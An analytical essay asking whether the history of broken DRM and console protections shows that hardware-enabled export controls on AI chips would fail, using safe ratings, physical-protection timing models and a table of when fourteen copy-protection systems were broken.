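# Whether "DRM always gets broken" is the right lesson for AI chip governance

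## The claim about copy protection and the AI chip controls it is used against

AI chips are the specialised processors on which companies train and run large AI systems. The United States has restricted their export to China since October 2022, but smugglers have been getting round the restrictions. Some engineers, think tanks and members of Congress therefore want controls built into the chips, so that an exporter could check where a chip is or a regulator could stop it from running for unauthorised users. Film studios and console makers have spent decades trying to control hardware in their customers' homes, a practice known as digital rights management (DRM). Critics of the chip controls often argue that somebody always broke DRM eventually, so somebody will break these controls too.

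### Why copy protection is hard

DRM is technology that limits what the owner of a device or a copy can do with it. The engineering text *Multimedia Applications of Multiprocessor Systems-on-Chips* (2007) lists the usual limits: which titles a customer may play, how many times, on how many devices and for how long. The player has to check the customer's permission and then play the film without opening an easy way round the check. A designer might, for instance, give the player only an analogue output, so that nobody can copy the digital file straight off the pins. Game consoles also use DRM. The Atari 2600 had none, so when other firms published games for it, Atari could only sue. Nintendo's NES of 1985 had a lockout chip, which Prado, in *Breaking the console*, considers the first serious attempt to control a console's software through hardware.

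Ordinary encryption protects a message from outsiders, and the two people who hold the key both want to keep the secret. With DRM, the customer is both the recipient and the person to guard against. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, gives the example of Netflix, which can scramble a film so well that nobody will ever unscramble it without the key. But the customer has paid to watch the film, so Netflix must also deliver the key, hidden somewhere in the customer's browser or app. The customer owns the machine and can spend as long as they like taking it apart to find the key.

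The EFF wrote its essay after the W3C, the web's main standards body, adopted a DRM standard in 2017 over the EFF's objections. The essay contains about as strong a form of the claim as any in print. The EFF says that skilled engineers spend years and millions of dollars on a protection scheme, which then "gets broken in days, by teenagers, with hobbyist equipment." It does not blame the engineers, because they have to close every hole while an attacker needs only one. That attacker may be a bored student, a self-taught amateur with a chip in the basement or a rival company with a full laboratory. Whoever finds the flaw can then write a program that lets anyone exploit it. The EFF also says that keys leak about as fast as the companies can revoke them.

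"In days" is too strong, even on the EFF's own evidence. Google bought the company behind Widevine, a DRM system for web video, in 2010. No independent researcher looked closely at how well it stopped videos from leaking until 2016, when David Livshits found that it was trivial to get round and always had been. A capable person may need only days to break a scheme once he starts, but even a weak scheme can stand for years before anyone tries.

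### The controls proposed for AI chips

Much of the vocabulary for chip controls comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank whose report *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, introduced the idea of "on-chip governance". The more common term now is "hardware-enabled mechanism", which means a function built into an AI chip or its firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip's parts) that reports on the chip or restricts its use. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) lists several kinds: switches that shut down the whole chip, verifiable reports of AI activity, licences in firmware, sealed-off areas of the processor and taps on the network between chips.

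Most of the other controls depend on attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed statement about its identity or the software it runs. The chip signs with a secret key, and someone far away can check the signature. Google already uses a method of this kind to confirm that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. The statement can be trusted only while the key stays secret and nobody has tampered with the part of the chip that signs. As with the Netflix key, the problem is that the chip's owner has physical possession of both.

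Location verification means checking roughly where a chip is, usually from how quickly it answers a server at a known place. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a version in which "landmark" servers in data centres around the world send the chip a signal and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes a time *t*, the chip is at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing, provided that the reply really came from that chip, which attestation has to establish. The method can't prove that a chip is far from a landmark, only that it is near one, because the owner can delay a reply but not speed it up. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports such checks, puts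 their accuracy at about 50 miles and says that a software update would be enough to add them.

An operating licence is a signed permission that a chip needs in order to run at all or at full speed. In the design that CNAS sketches, a security module on the chip looks for a licence key, which the manufacturer or a regulator renews from time to time, and blocks the chip if it finds none. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*, a later CNAS working paper from December 2024, describes a variant called offline licensing. The licence covers a set amount of computation, a meter on the chip counts it down, and the chip slows or stops when the allowance runs out. Because licences need renewing, the maker can also require owners to install the latest security fixes to keep using the chip.

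The operating licence resembles DRM more than the other controls do, because it withholds something the owner wants, on a device the owner holds, until a remote party consents. A location check only produces evidence of where a chip is, so defeating it means getting a false report accepted rather than getting a locked chip to run.

### The parallel with DRM

The security researcher Chris Rohlf (2024) drew the parallel in an April essay responding to the CNAS report and another from the RAND Corporation. Both reports propose chips that check a signed licence before doing certain work and then report on their use. Rohlf thought this approach looked "conceptually very similar" to DRM in design, enforcement and implementation.

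Rohlf, like the EFF, starts with a control that is in the adversary's hands, but his adversary is a state. A state can buy large numbers of the chips to experiment on, extract the firmware and search it for mistakes, or steal the source code from its developers. Putting the control in hardware makes it harder to defeat, but also more expensive and less flexible, and Rohlf thinks that having to use known physical attacks would usually not stop a state. Flaws are also harder to fix after the sale than in ordinary software, because the adversary already has the chip. He concludes that the implementation would have to be "near perfect to provide long term value".

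Rohlf is more exact than the EFF about what would make a control worth having. Defeating it must take extreme effort and expense, and the attacker must have to repeat that for every further chip. If every chip carries the same programming error, and the error lets an intruder run any code, the first bypass may take months of work and the ten-thousandth almost none. Security engineers call this a class break, meaning one discovery that defeats every unit of a design with little extra work per unit. If instead each chip derives its own secret from tiny physical irregularities in its silicon, and the attacker needs custom equipment to extract each one, then ten thousand chips require ten thousand extractions. A history of broken protections would list both designs as "broken", but only the first break would give a smuggler enough usable chips for a data centre.

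He also argues in the essay that even an unbreakable control would have to be on every sufficiently powerful chip. Otherwise, a buyer who wants to avoid it will get chips that lack it, and China is investing heavily in making its own chips.

### The supporters' answer

CNAS argues that chips already sold by AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia have many of the features its proposals need. The iPhone uses such features to block unauthorised applications, and many multiplayer games rely on a security chip in the player's computer to keep out cheats. *Tamper Resistance*, a textbook chapter by Ross Anderson, lists a wider range of products, including bank cards, SIM cards, pay-TV decoders, toner cartridges and the modules inside ticket machines.

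Wide use of these devices is weak evidence here, because many of their owners don't want to defeat them. Google checks its own chips in buildings it guards. The part of a phone that stores a fingerprint protects the phone's owner against thieves. Pay-TV cards and toner cartridges are closer to a smuggled AI chip, because the customer would gain by breaking the control.

The CNAS report addresses the historical objection in a section titled "The Track Record of Similar Technology". Rohlf thinks its examples are good and singles out the one that goes against the general pattern, Apple's Secure Enclave, the security module in the iPhone, which has largely held up against attack in recent years. CNAS used the same example in December 2024, when it called the module highly reliable and contrasted it with the Clipper chip, an encryption device from the US National Security Agency with a built-in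 back door for officials. The Secure Enclave is a fair example because it helps stop owners from installing software that Apple has not approved, which some owners want to do. Rohlf replies that little is at stake in a jailbreak (the removal of the maker's limits on a phone), and that anyone who wants to defeat an export control will spend far more than jailbreakers do. That seems right. The iPhone shows that a mass-produced device can stay secure against its owners for years, but not how well it would withstand attack by a government laboratory.

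CNAS concedes in its report that commercial security features are not typically built to resist a well-resourced attacker with physical access, and that they need hardening before anyone relies on them for export controls. Later research supports this concern. In 2025 Georgia Tech announced that its researcher Daniel Genkin had found major hardware weaknesses in trusted execution environments, the sealed-off areas of a processor on which CNAS wants to base verification. Because the features need hardening, CNAS proposes introducing the controls in stages. Exporters would first include a simple firmware licence with chips bound for places where smuggling is likely. The next chips would be tamper-evident, meaning that interference leaves traces an inspector can find. Only later generations would approach being tamper-proof, meaning that interference fails or destroys the device. CNAS estimated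 that the engineering would take leading firms 18 months to four years.

Newer proposals aim to remove the weak points in advance. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) acknowledges that a firmware switch could have single points of failure, and proposes thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which checks for permission separately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) instead proposes one supervising processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares the two. Scattered blocks provide redundancy, but no shared enclosure protects them. A single enclosure is easier to harden, but the whole system then depends on it. Redundancy also doesn't protect against a flaw in the block's design, since every copy would contain it.

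By 2026 supporters disagreed about how much remained to be done. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) holds that the main obstacle to governing AI through hardware is adoption, with technical feasibility a lesser problem. That is hard to reconcile with Ansari's review of 20 mechanisms, which finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, likewise list protection against tampering, possibly by states, among the open problems.

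Opponents of chip controls have moved some way from the DRM argument. The Semiconductor Industry Association and the lobby group TechNet did write in July 2025 that a bill in Congress to require location checks might impose rules "without achieving its stated goals", as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported. But most of the published objections concern trust, and would apply even if nobody ever broke a chip control. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* warns that foreign buyers may turn to suppliers whose chips carry no American enforcement mechanism, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that the mandated mechanism could create new vulnerabilities.

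### Two claims in one argument

The argument from DRM joins two claims that need different evidence:

1. Every copy-protection scheme eventually fell.
2. Therefore a control built into AI chips would fail at its purpose.

The first is a claim about history, and the word "eventually" makes it very hard to refute. An unbroken scheme is not a counterexample, because it may still be broken later. The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013 and was not reported hacked until March 2026, in the blog post *The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026). Under this claim, that console is as much a confirmation as a scheme that lasted a weekend. To test the claim properly, one has to ask how long each scheme lasted and against whom.

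The second claim does not follow from the first without two further premises. One is that what holds for copy protection also holds for chips. Rohlf and CNAS are arguing about this premise when they compare smugglers with jailbreakers. The other, which the critics seldom state, is that a control has failed at its purpose if someone can eventually bypass it. Whether that is true depends on the purpose, and supporters of chip controls have named several. Aarne told Federal News Network that the important thing is to prevent very large operations, which a few chips freed from controls would not make possible. An amendment that the House Rules Committee (2025) published cites helping to detect smuggling as a reason for location checks. Fist, in remarks on CNAS's website (2024), compared chip mechanisms to the seismometers that detect underground nuclear tests. Arms-control treaties rely on seismometers,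 which do not stop tests. Ansari similarly argues that the standard for hardware should be evidence of tampering, as in international nuclear inspections, rather than absolute resistance to it.

The EFF, which makes the first claim most forcefully, rejects the missing premise in the case of DRM. It believes that DRM served its owners well even after people had broken it. It argues that the technology never had to stop copying, because its real use was to support legal threats. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 makes it an offence to bypass DRM commercially, with up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first conviction, so even weak DRM gives a company grounds to threaten competitors and researchers. Gaining that legal power may not have been the studios' only motive.

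A smuggling case that CNAS recounts shows why the purpose of a chip control matters. A smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre to satisfy inspectors and then shipped them to China. A control meant to keep every such chip from ever running in China is defeated by one reliable bypass, whenever it comes, so the second claim follows easily from the first. But if the control is meant to alert somebody within weeks that 2,400 chips have stopped responding from Malaysia, a bypass that arrives five years later would not have helped that smuggler.

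## Deciding what would count as success

People call a protection "broken" after any of four events, and years can pass between them. The first public break is a demonstration that someone can defeat the protection on some version of the product. A usable bypass is a method that people other than its discoverer can apply to get the forbidden use. Mass use comes when a large share of owners apply it. Finally, the protection's purpose fails when its maker suffers the loss the protection was meant to prevent.

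A hypothetical karaoke machine plays only songs from its maker's shop. The maker sells a million machines in January 2020, each at a loss, and needs three years of song sales to earn the money back. In August 2020, after weeks of work with laboratory equipment, a student plays a pirated song on one machine at a conference. In January 2022 a website publishes instructions that anyone can follow in an evening with $80 of parts. By January 2024, 100,000 owners have followed them. The protection lasted seven months if we count to the conference, two years if we count to the website, and four years if we count to mass use. The maker's accountants would say that it worked, because the maker had earned its money back by January 2023, as planned.

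The purpose can also be defeated early. Suppose each machine also contained an album the maker had promised to keep secret until December 2020. The student could have released it in August, long before the website existed. A counterfeiter who found the same flaw in March and kept quiet could have done the same damage without appearing in any public record.

In *Copyright and DRM*, another chapter of his security textbook, Ross Anderson describes working in 1981 for a company that sold stock-control systems to shops. Every few months the system displayed a fault number and told the customer to ring technical support, who checked the caller's licence and gave out a password for the next few months. This was in effect an operating licence, and a customer who understood it could have defeated it easily. It worked because the person who saw the message was usually a junior clerk who rang the office,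 which a chip smuggler would not do.

Critics of chip controls could quote a line from the same chapter, "kids with debuggers will always break your scheme eventually". Anderson is writing about programs that run entirely on the customer's computer. He makes an exception for schemes that keep some critical code where the customer can't copy it, such as in a plug-in device or on a remote server.

### Delay, attacker cost and detection

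Three quantities are more informative to a buyer than a yes-or-no verdict. The first is delay, the time in months or years from release to a usable bypass. A buyer can calculate it from two dates but needs some knowledge of who was trying to break the protection to interpret it, as Widevine's six years without scrutiny showed.

The attacker's cost, in money, is the one-off cost of finding the bypass plus the cost of applying it to each unit. An estimate needs the hours of skilled labour, the price or rent of the equipment, the number of units the attacker ruins while learning and the number he wants to unlock. The result means little until one says who the attacker is. O'Gara and colleagues call a chip tamper-proof if no relevant attacker can afford to tamper with it, and only tamper-resistant if some can. The same enclosure could therefore be tamper-proof against a smuggling ring but only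 tamper-resistant against a state.

Proposals for AI controls assume very different attackers. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mainly addresses a secret non-state project with a budget of about $1 billion. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, assume states that may spend billions of dollars just to defeat the checks. They therefore want checks to make a violation several orders of magnitude harder, for example by making a forbidden training run take more than 100 times as long, so that a three-month run would take more than 25 years.

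Detection is the probability that the defender learns within a set time, say 30 days, that someone has tampered with a chip, moved it or silenced it. This is harder to measure than delay because the defender has no record of the tampering it missed. To estimate it, a friendly team would have to tamper with a known number of chips and count how many the system reports. The trial would also have to count false alarms, which can be expensive. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson points out that a security module that destroys itself when frozen can't travel reliably by air, since aircraft holds can get as cold as −40°C. His team has bought modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived.

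Software companies have also used detection to some extent. They catch large-scale counterfeiters by monitoring the serial numbers that customers register online, and can do so even when the copy protection has failed.

### Safes and the minutes they last

Laboratories have rated safes in this way for decades. The American standard, ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005), has classes from TL-15 to TXTL-60X6. TL means that the testers attack the safe with tools, TRTL adds a cutting torch and TXTL adds explosives. The number is the length of the attack in minutes, and X6 means that the testers attack the body of the safe as well as the door. A TL-15 safe has therefore withstood 15 minutes of expert work on its door. The retailer Dean Safe notes in *Truth About TL Ratings* that the clock stops while the testers replace a broken drill bit.

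Cheaper products get easier tests. According to UL Solutions' *Anti-theft Device Testing and Certification*, one technician attacks the lowest grade of gun safe with common hand tools for five minutes. Technicians attack the highest grade with the most advanced tools for ten minutes, and the safe passes only if they can't make a hole larger than two square inches.

In Britain, BRE Global's *Loss Prevention Standard LPS 1175* (2020) rates doors, fences, cabinets and many other products on how well they resist break-ins. Each rating combines a letter from A to H, for the tool kit and number of attackers, with a number from 1 to 20, for the minutes the product must hold. An F5 door holds for at least five minutes against two people with the F tools. BRE Global thinks someone who needs ten minutes against the same attack is more likely to get them by installing two F5 barriers, one behind the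 other, than by finding a single F10 door.

The minutes in a safe's rating differ in two ways from the time a DRM scheme lasted before it was broken. Safe testers start at once and count only the time when a tool is in use, whereas the DRM figure also includes any years when nobody was trying. And a burglar who has drilled through one safe still has to drill through the next, but a class break lets an attacker defeat other chips of the same design without repeating that work, so a single rating in hours would be misleading for chips.

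Computer security has borrowed part of the method. In 1991 IBM sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations. It later designed the 4758, a security module used by banks, to withstand funded organisations. The module earned the US government's highest rating at the time for tamper resistance. Anderson and his students attacked it from 2000 to 2005 and never found a way through the hardware, but they found that the banking software most customers ran on it would leak PINs or keys if a programmer sent it the right series of commands. The rating was accurate, but it covered only the part the laboratory had tested, just as a TL-15 rating covers only a safe's door.

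IBM's attacker classes are also dated. Anderson says that clever outsiders now rent equipment that only funded organisations used to have, so any cost estimate for a chip attack should include the date it was made.

### Detection, delay and response

A safe that lasts 15 minutes is most useful when somebody will arrive within 15 minutes. American law on storing the most tightly controlled drugs addresses both the delay and the response. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Physical security controls for non-practitioners* (2002) requires a safe that resists 10 man-minutes of forced entry, which is one person for ten minutes or two for five, and 30 man-minutes of entry by stealth. If the type and quantity of the drugs require it, the safe must also have an alarm that alerts the police, a security company or a control room that operates round the clock. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title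 21 Sections 1301.72–1301.77* (2024) has the same figures.

Engineers who protect nuclear sites have turned this into a general model. Sandia National Laboratories' *Basics of Physical Protection Systems* (2010), a set of training slides from an American government laboratory, treats detection, delay and response as parts of one system. Delay counts only after detection, because guards who don't know about an intruder can't use the time. (Delay can help without any alarm if the protected thing loses value as it ages, as a new video game or an AI chip does.)

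Aragon (2013), in *Physical Protection System Design*, calls the condition for success timely detection. In symbols, let *T* be the time the attacker needs for the whole task, *d* the time from the start of the attack to the first alarm, and *R* the time the defender needs to check the alarm and get people to the scene. The defender can interrupt the attacker only if

*T* − *d* > *R*

The defense can succeed only if, when the alarm goes off, the attacker still needs more time to finish than the defender needs to respond. The critical detection point is the last point on the attacker's route where an alarm would still be early enough.

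For example, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US defence manual, gives times for an intruder who climbs a fence, crosses open ground, breaks through an outer door and a hardened inner door, and then works inside the room. At the midpoints of the manual's ranges, the fence takes 9 seconds, the outer door 90, the inner door 180 and the work inside 180. Crossing 600 feet of open ground adds 60 seconds, so *T* is 519 seconds, or 8 minutes 39 seconds, which matches the manual's own total. Suppose the guards need five minutes.

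| Where the first alarm sounds | Time the intruder still needs | Result with a 5-minute response |
|---|---|---|
| Top of the fence | 8 min 30 s | Guards arrive with 3 min 30 s to spare |
| Outer door, as it opens | 6 min | Guards arrive with 1 min to spare |
| Inner door, as it opens | 3 min | Guards arrive 2 min too late |

The outer door is the critical detection point. If the guards needed seven minutes instead of five, only the alarm on the fence would be early enough. If they still needed five, but the room contained a locked cage that took three minutes to cut open, even the alarm on the inner door would be early enough. Adding three minutes to the climb to the top of the fence would not help, because the delay would come before any alarm had sounded.

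A defender can gain something even when the condition fails. Winn Schwartau, writing in *Cyber Defense Magazine*, considers a jewellery shop with only plate glass between the street and the stock. The glass provides no delay, but the alarm sounds within a second and the robbers expect the police in about two minutes, so they get away with only the jewellery they can grab in that time.

Real systems also fail by chance. A training module from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) separates the probabilities of sensing the attacker, recognising the alarm as a real attack, reaching the attacker in time and overcoming him. If each is 90 percent and they are independent, the whole system works about 66 percent of the time. Sandia National Laboratories' *U.S. Domestic Small Modular Reactor Physical Protection System Analysis* (2021) reports its results in this form. In one scenario, with up to six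 saboteurs and an off-site response force, the defence succeeded 78 percent of the time. An engineer can use that figure to decide whether to add another door or move the guards closer, even though it doesn't classify the system as "broken" or "unbroken".

### Purposes that allow no failures

A critic can accept all of this and still answer that 78 percent is useless when a single failure defeats the purpose. Someone who steals a trained AI model once can copy it as often as they like. If a treaty exists to prevent a dangerous training run, one secret run means it has failed, however many compliant data centres the inspectors have checked. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sets the standard for such treaties this high, requiring that no monitored facility violate the agreement and that all chips above the threshold, new or existing, end up in monitored facilities.

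The critic is right about the stolen model because, as with a film, one unprotected copy on the internet can supply everyone. A control that only delays or discourages theft can't guarantee that no copy ever escapes, however successful DRM has been.

Computing power differs from DRM-protected media because chips can't be downloaded. Someone who unlocks 100 chips gains only the computing power of those chips and has to physically obtain any more. If the purpose is to limit the total computing power in the wrong hands, leakage matters in proportion to its size. Suppose a buyer would smuggle 100,000 chips without controls, but gets only 5,000 working chips with controls in place. The controls have kept 95 percent of the computing power from him, even though they were broken 5,000 times.

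Preventing a secret training run lies between these two cases, since leaked chips don't undermine that goal until there are enough of them for a run. How many is enough depends on the limit. Among the proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four set limits, which range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations per training run. If each leaked chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, 10,000 of them would need three days to reach 10²⁴ operations, 29 days to reach 10²⁵ and almost eight years to reach 10²⁷, so a leak of that size would defeat the strictest limit but be tolerable under the loosest.

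The tolerance is also likely to shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten expect better algorithms to reduce the computing power that a dangerous model requires, so a treaty would have to lower its limit over time. Smaller facilities are harder to find. Satellites can reliably spot a data centre of about 10,000 H100s, which draws some 10 megawatts, but 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with no unusual cooling equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips are unaccounted for. Most may have innocent owners, but a strict treaty would start with that uncertainty even if the locks on all new chips were unbreakable.

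For purposes with little or no tolerance, then, a chip control isn't enough on its own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) predicts that on-chip mechanisms will have design flaws that nobody can repair, unless governments make a major effort, possibly including replacing millions of chips. Scher and Thiergart think weaker measures are still worth having if governments combine several. Three independent checks that each miss 30 percent of violations would together miss under 3 percent. But if one stolen key defeats all three, the checks aren't independent, and together they still miss 30 percent.

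Timing also helps, because inspectors who notice a secret month-long training run in its first week have about three weeks to stop it. But Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and do not specify the response that would follow. Without a value for *R*, nobody can say whether three weeks would be enough.

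## Compiling a fair record of what was broken and when

The history of DRM is more useful for measuring delay than for measuring attacker cost or detection. People have counted broken schemes for years, usually without saying what they were counting. In April 2007, analysts at the market-research firm Yankee Group wrote that hackers had broken every "mainstream DRM implementation", as Prince (2007) reported in *DRM vs. Hackers*. Their examples were the protections on DVDs, Apple's music downloads and high-definition discs, and they were right about all three. But the word "mainstream" excluded the Super Audio CD, a high-quality music disc that had been on sale for eight years without a public tool for copying it.

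Microsoft's Tony Chen made a similar count from the defender's side in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019). He said that hackers had modified every console since the first Atari to play pirated games, until the Xbox One and the PlayStation 4. Both had been on sale for almost six years, and he said that nobody had cracked either to allow piracy or cheating. His first claim is too strong, since the Atari 2600 had no lock to break. The second was right about the Xbox One, but whether it was right about the PlayStation 4 depends on what counts as a crack.

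### The PlayStation 4 and the coding rules

By January 2018, almost two years before Chen's talk, PlayStation 4 owners could play copied games if their console still ran firmware 4.05, a version from 2016. In May 2018 hackers released a tool for version 5.05, which was only a few months old. If a break on any version counts, the PlayStation 4 was broken 50 months after its release and Chen was wrong.

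Chen may have been thinking of a console whose owner installs every update. Sony had replaced each of those versions before the tool for it came out, so an up-to-date PlayStation 4 was still secure in 2019. Judging security by the latest version is reasonable for a games business, because most customers want to play online and have to update. It is less suitable for AI chips, since a smuggler can keep a chip on old firmware for as long as the chip will run on it.

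The record below therefore counts a break on any version. The other rules are:

1. The clock starts when the product first goes on sale in any country. For Widevine, which existed earlier as a small company's product, it starts when Google bought the company.
2. To count as a first public break, a demonstration must show decrypted films or music, or control of a console beyond the sandbox, the sealed-off space in which it runs an app. A credible claim counts even if its author keeps the method secret.
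3. For a usable bypass, the forbidden use is copying the films or music, or playing copied games made for that console. Running home-made software is not enough.
4. If a system has no known usable bypass, its clock stops at the last date for which a source describes its condition.

The third rule matters because some owners only want to run their own programs, while the makers mainly want to stop piracy. A stricter or looser rule would move several of the dates by years.

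### Films and music

The DVD's encryption, the Content Scrambling System (CSS), was weak from the start. Hollywood refused to release its best films on the new discs without copy protection, so the manufacturers added CSS at the last minute. They chose a 40-bit key to satisfy American export rules, but *Copyright and DRM* puts the effective length at only 16 bits because of poor design. An attacker had to try about 65,000 keys instead of a trillion.

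Specialists knew about the weakness when the DVD was launched, but DeCSS, the program that made copying easy, did not appear until October 1999, 35 months after the first players. Anderson explains the timing by demand. Computer makers had begun to fit DVD drives, but Linux, a free operating system with millions of users, had no approved player, so its users had to break CSS or switch to Windows. Jon Lech Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, worked out the algorithm and wrote DeCSS. The delay reflects when people began to want a bypass more than how hard it was to make one.

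HD DVD and Blu-ray used a stronger system, AACS, whose operators could replace keys that leaked. The first discs went on sale in the spring of 2006, and that December a hobbyist showed that he could copy them. By May 2007 the company SlySoft was selling a program that defeated even the newest version. Alec Main of Cloakware, a software-security firm, told Prince that the fault lay mostly with player programs on ordinary computers, which left the key in memory, where it stood out from the data around it. A security flaw in one licensed player was enough to expose discs that also worked in more secure ones.

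The Super Audio CD's copy protection lasted about 12 years. Ordinary computer drives could not read the protected layer, and few people had a reason to try. It was broken in 2011, partly because early PlayStation 3 consoles could play the discs and hackers had by then broken the PlayStation 3. The times the two systems lasted are therefore not independent.

Widevine, Google's system for web video, has three security levels, so it could reasonably take up more than one row. The lowest, L3, relies on software alone. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems*, by Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, traces its failures after the 2016 flaw. In 2019 the researcher Buchanan recovered L3 keys, and working code circulated on GitHub until Google had most of it removed in 2020. In 2022 another team recovered L3's root secret through an old device that streaming services still supported, but this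 gave them only low-quality video. The highest level, L1, keeps keys and decrypted video inside an isolated area of the processor. The researcher Zhao broke into it on Qualcomm chips, which does not show that the same method works on other makers' chips.

### Consoles

Hackers broke the Xbox 360 at least four times. Tom's Hardware's *Modder finishes nine-year Xbox 360 voltage glitch mod with a $4 microcontroller* lists altered software for the disc drive in 2006, an attack on the hypervisor (the program that supervises the rest of the system) in 2007, a wiring method in 2009, and an attack on the main processor in 2011. Microsoft closed most of these holes with updates. The 2006 method let people play copied discs but not run their own programs, so someone interested only in home-made software would date the break to 2007. Under the rule used here, the break came in 2006, six months after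 launch.

The Nintendo Switch had a flaw in its boot ROM, the permanent code a chip runs first at startup. Nintendo could not fix it with an update. According to Comptoir du Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026), the flaw affects the first consoles from 2017 and some from 2018. Owners of later consoles have to install an extra chip to jailbreak them. "The Switch was broken in 2018" is therefore true of the model but not of every console on sale that year.

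The date the PlayStation 5 was broken varies by more than three years depending on the rule used. In November 2021 a hacking group, fail0verflow, claimed to have the console's root keys, and a Google security engineer showed another break the same weekend. Neither published a method. Schneier (2021), in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5*, took the hacks as further evidence that nobody can secure a computer in its attackers' hands. By 2023 people could play copied games on consoles with old firmware. Relapse, a tool that works on firmware 7.00 to 13.60, came out in September 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New PS5 Relapse jailbreak enables homebrew and Switch emulation* noted that this covered every reasonably recent console whose owner had not updated within the last week or so.

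According to *There's Only One Way the PS5 Jailbreak Wars Can End* (Barr, 2026), the Relapse jailbreak gave practically any PlayStation 5 free access to full game libraries. Sony responded with several updates, the latest on 21 October 2026. Some new games already require firmware that Relapse does not support, so owners have to choose between those games and the jailbreak. The delay was 70 months, instead of about 32, when measured to the first tool that worked on most consoles.

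A console can be called "hacked" even when the breach is minor, as happened with the Switch 2. Someone ran unapproved code on it the day it went on sale in June 2025. In *Switch 2 has been hacked on day 1*, Racinowska called this a tiny crack in the surface. A later exploit worked on all firmware versions but was confined to the app sandbox, according to Notebookcheck's *Switch 2*.

In October 2026 Sammy Hajhamid went further, with help from OpenAI's programming tool Codex. His method can modify games and run home-made software with system privileges, but it does not reach the kernel, the core of the operating system, or run copied commercial games. Nintendo withdrew the app the method depends on from its shop. *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026) reports that by 10 November an update had apparently closed the hole too. Reports then spread that somebody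 had hacked the new firmware, but NewsBreak's *Switch 2 Firmware 23.5.0 Has Apparently Been Hacked* carried a correction saying that the hacker had extracted a file from a game cartridge, not from the console's system.

On 15 July 2024, two developers released Collateral Damage, a partial break of the Xbox One and its successor, the Xbox Series. It took over the part of the system that runs apps. One of the developers said it was not a jailbreak, and De Meo reported in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that it did not allow piracy. It gave owners roughly the powers that Microsoft already offered in its developer mode.

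A correction like NewsBreak's applies here, because the partial break did more than the word "partial" suggests. Xbox One Research's *A few things have happened since the last news recap* (2024) describes a related method that uses a flaw in one game to copy games out of the console. Piracy also requires another console to accept the copy. Microsoft patched Collateral Damage and withdrew the app it used.

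In March 2026, more than a decade after the Xbox One's release, Markus Gaasedelen broke it completely by attacking the boot ROM on its main chip. TechSpot called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Schneier (2026) called it an impressive feat in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*.

### Fifteen systems

The release dates, and the break dates marked with an asterisk, are those commonly given in the press. The sources in the last column do not confirm them, and some of these dates may be off by a month or two. A dash means the row has no separate source.

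| System | On sale | First public break | Usable bypass | Delay in months | Versions affected | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVD (CSS) | Nov 1996 | Oct 1999* | Oct 1999* | 35 | All discs | *Copyright and DRM* |
| Super Audio CD | May 1999 | Mid-2011* | Mid-2011* | About 146 | All discs, using an early PlayStation 3 | – |
| Xbox | Nov 2001 | May 2002* | May 2002* | 6 | Consoles with an added chip | – |
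| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | Mar 2006* | May 2006* | 6 | Consoles with altered disc-drive software | Tom's Hardware |
| HD DVD and Blu-ray (AACS) | Mar 2006 | Dec 2006* | By May 2007 | At most 14 | Discs then on sale | Prince |
| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Jan 2010* | Aug 2010* | 45 | Firmware 3.41 | – |
| Widevine | 2010 | 2016 | By 2020 | At most 120 | Lowest security level | Rafi and colleagues |
| Nintendo 3DS | Feb 2011 | Jan 2013* | Aug 2013* | 30 | Firmware up to 4.5 | – |
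| PS Vita | Dec 2011 | Jul 2016* | Aug 2016* | 56 | Firmware 3.60 | – |
| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | Dec 2015* | Jan 2018* | 50 | Firmware 4.05, later others | – |
| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | Jul 2024 (partial) | Mar 2026 at the earliest | 148 or more | Boot ROM of the main chip | Xbox One Research; TechSpot |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | Dec 2017* | Jun 2018* | 15 | Consoles from 2017 and some from 2018 | Comptoir du Hardware |
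| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | Nov 2021 | 2023* | About 32 | Old firmware; most consoles from Sep 2026 | Schneier; Tom's Hardware |
| Xbox Series | Nov 2020 | Jul 2024 (partial) | None by Aug 2024 | More than 45 | System versions up to 25398.4909 | Xbox One Research |
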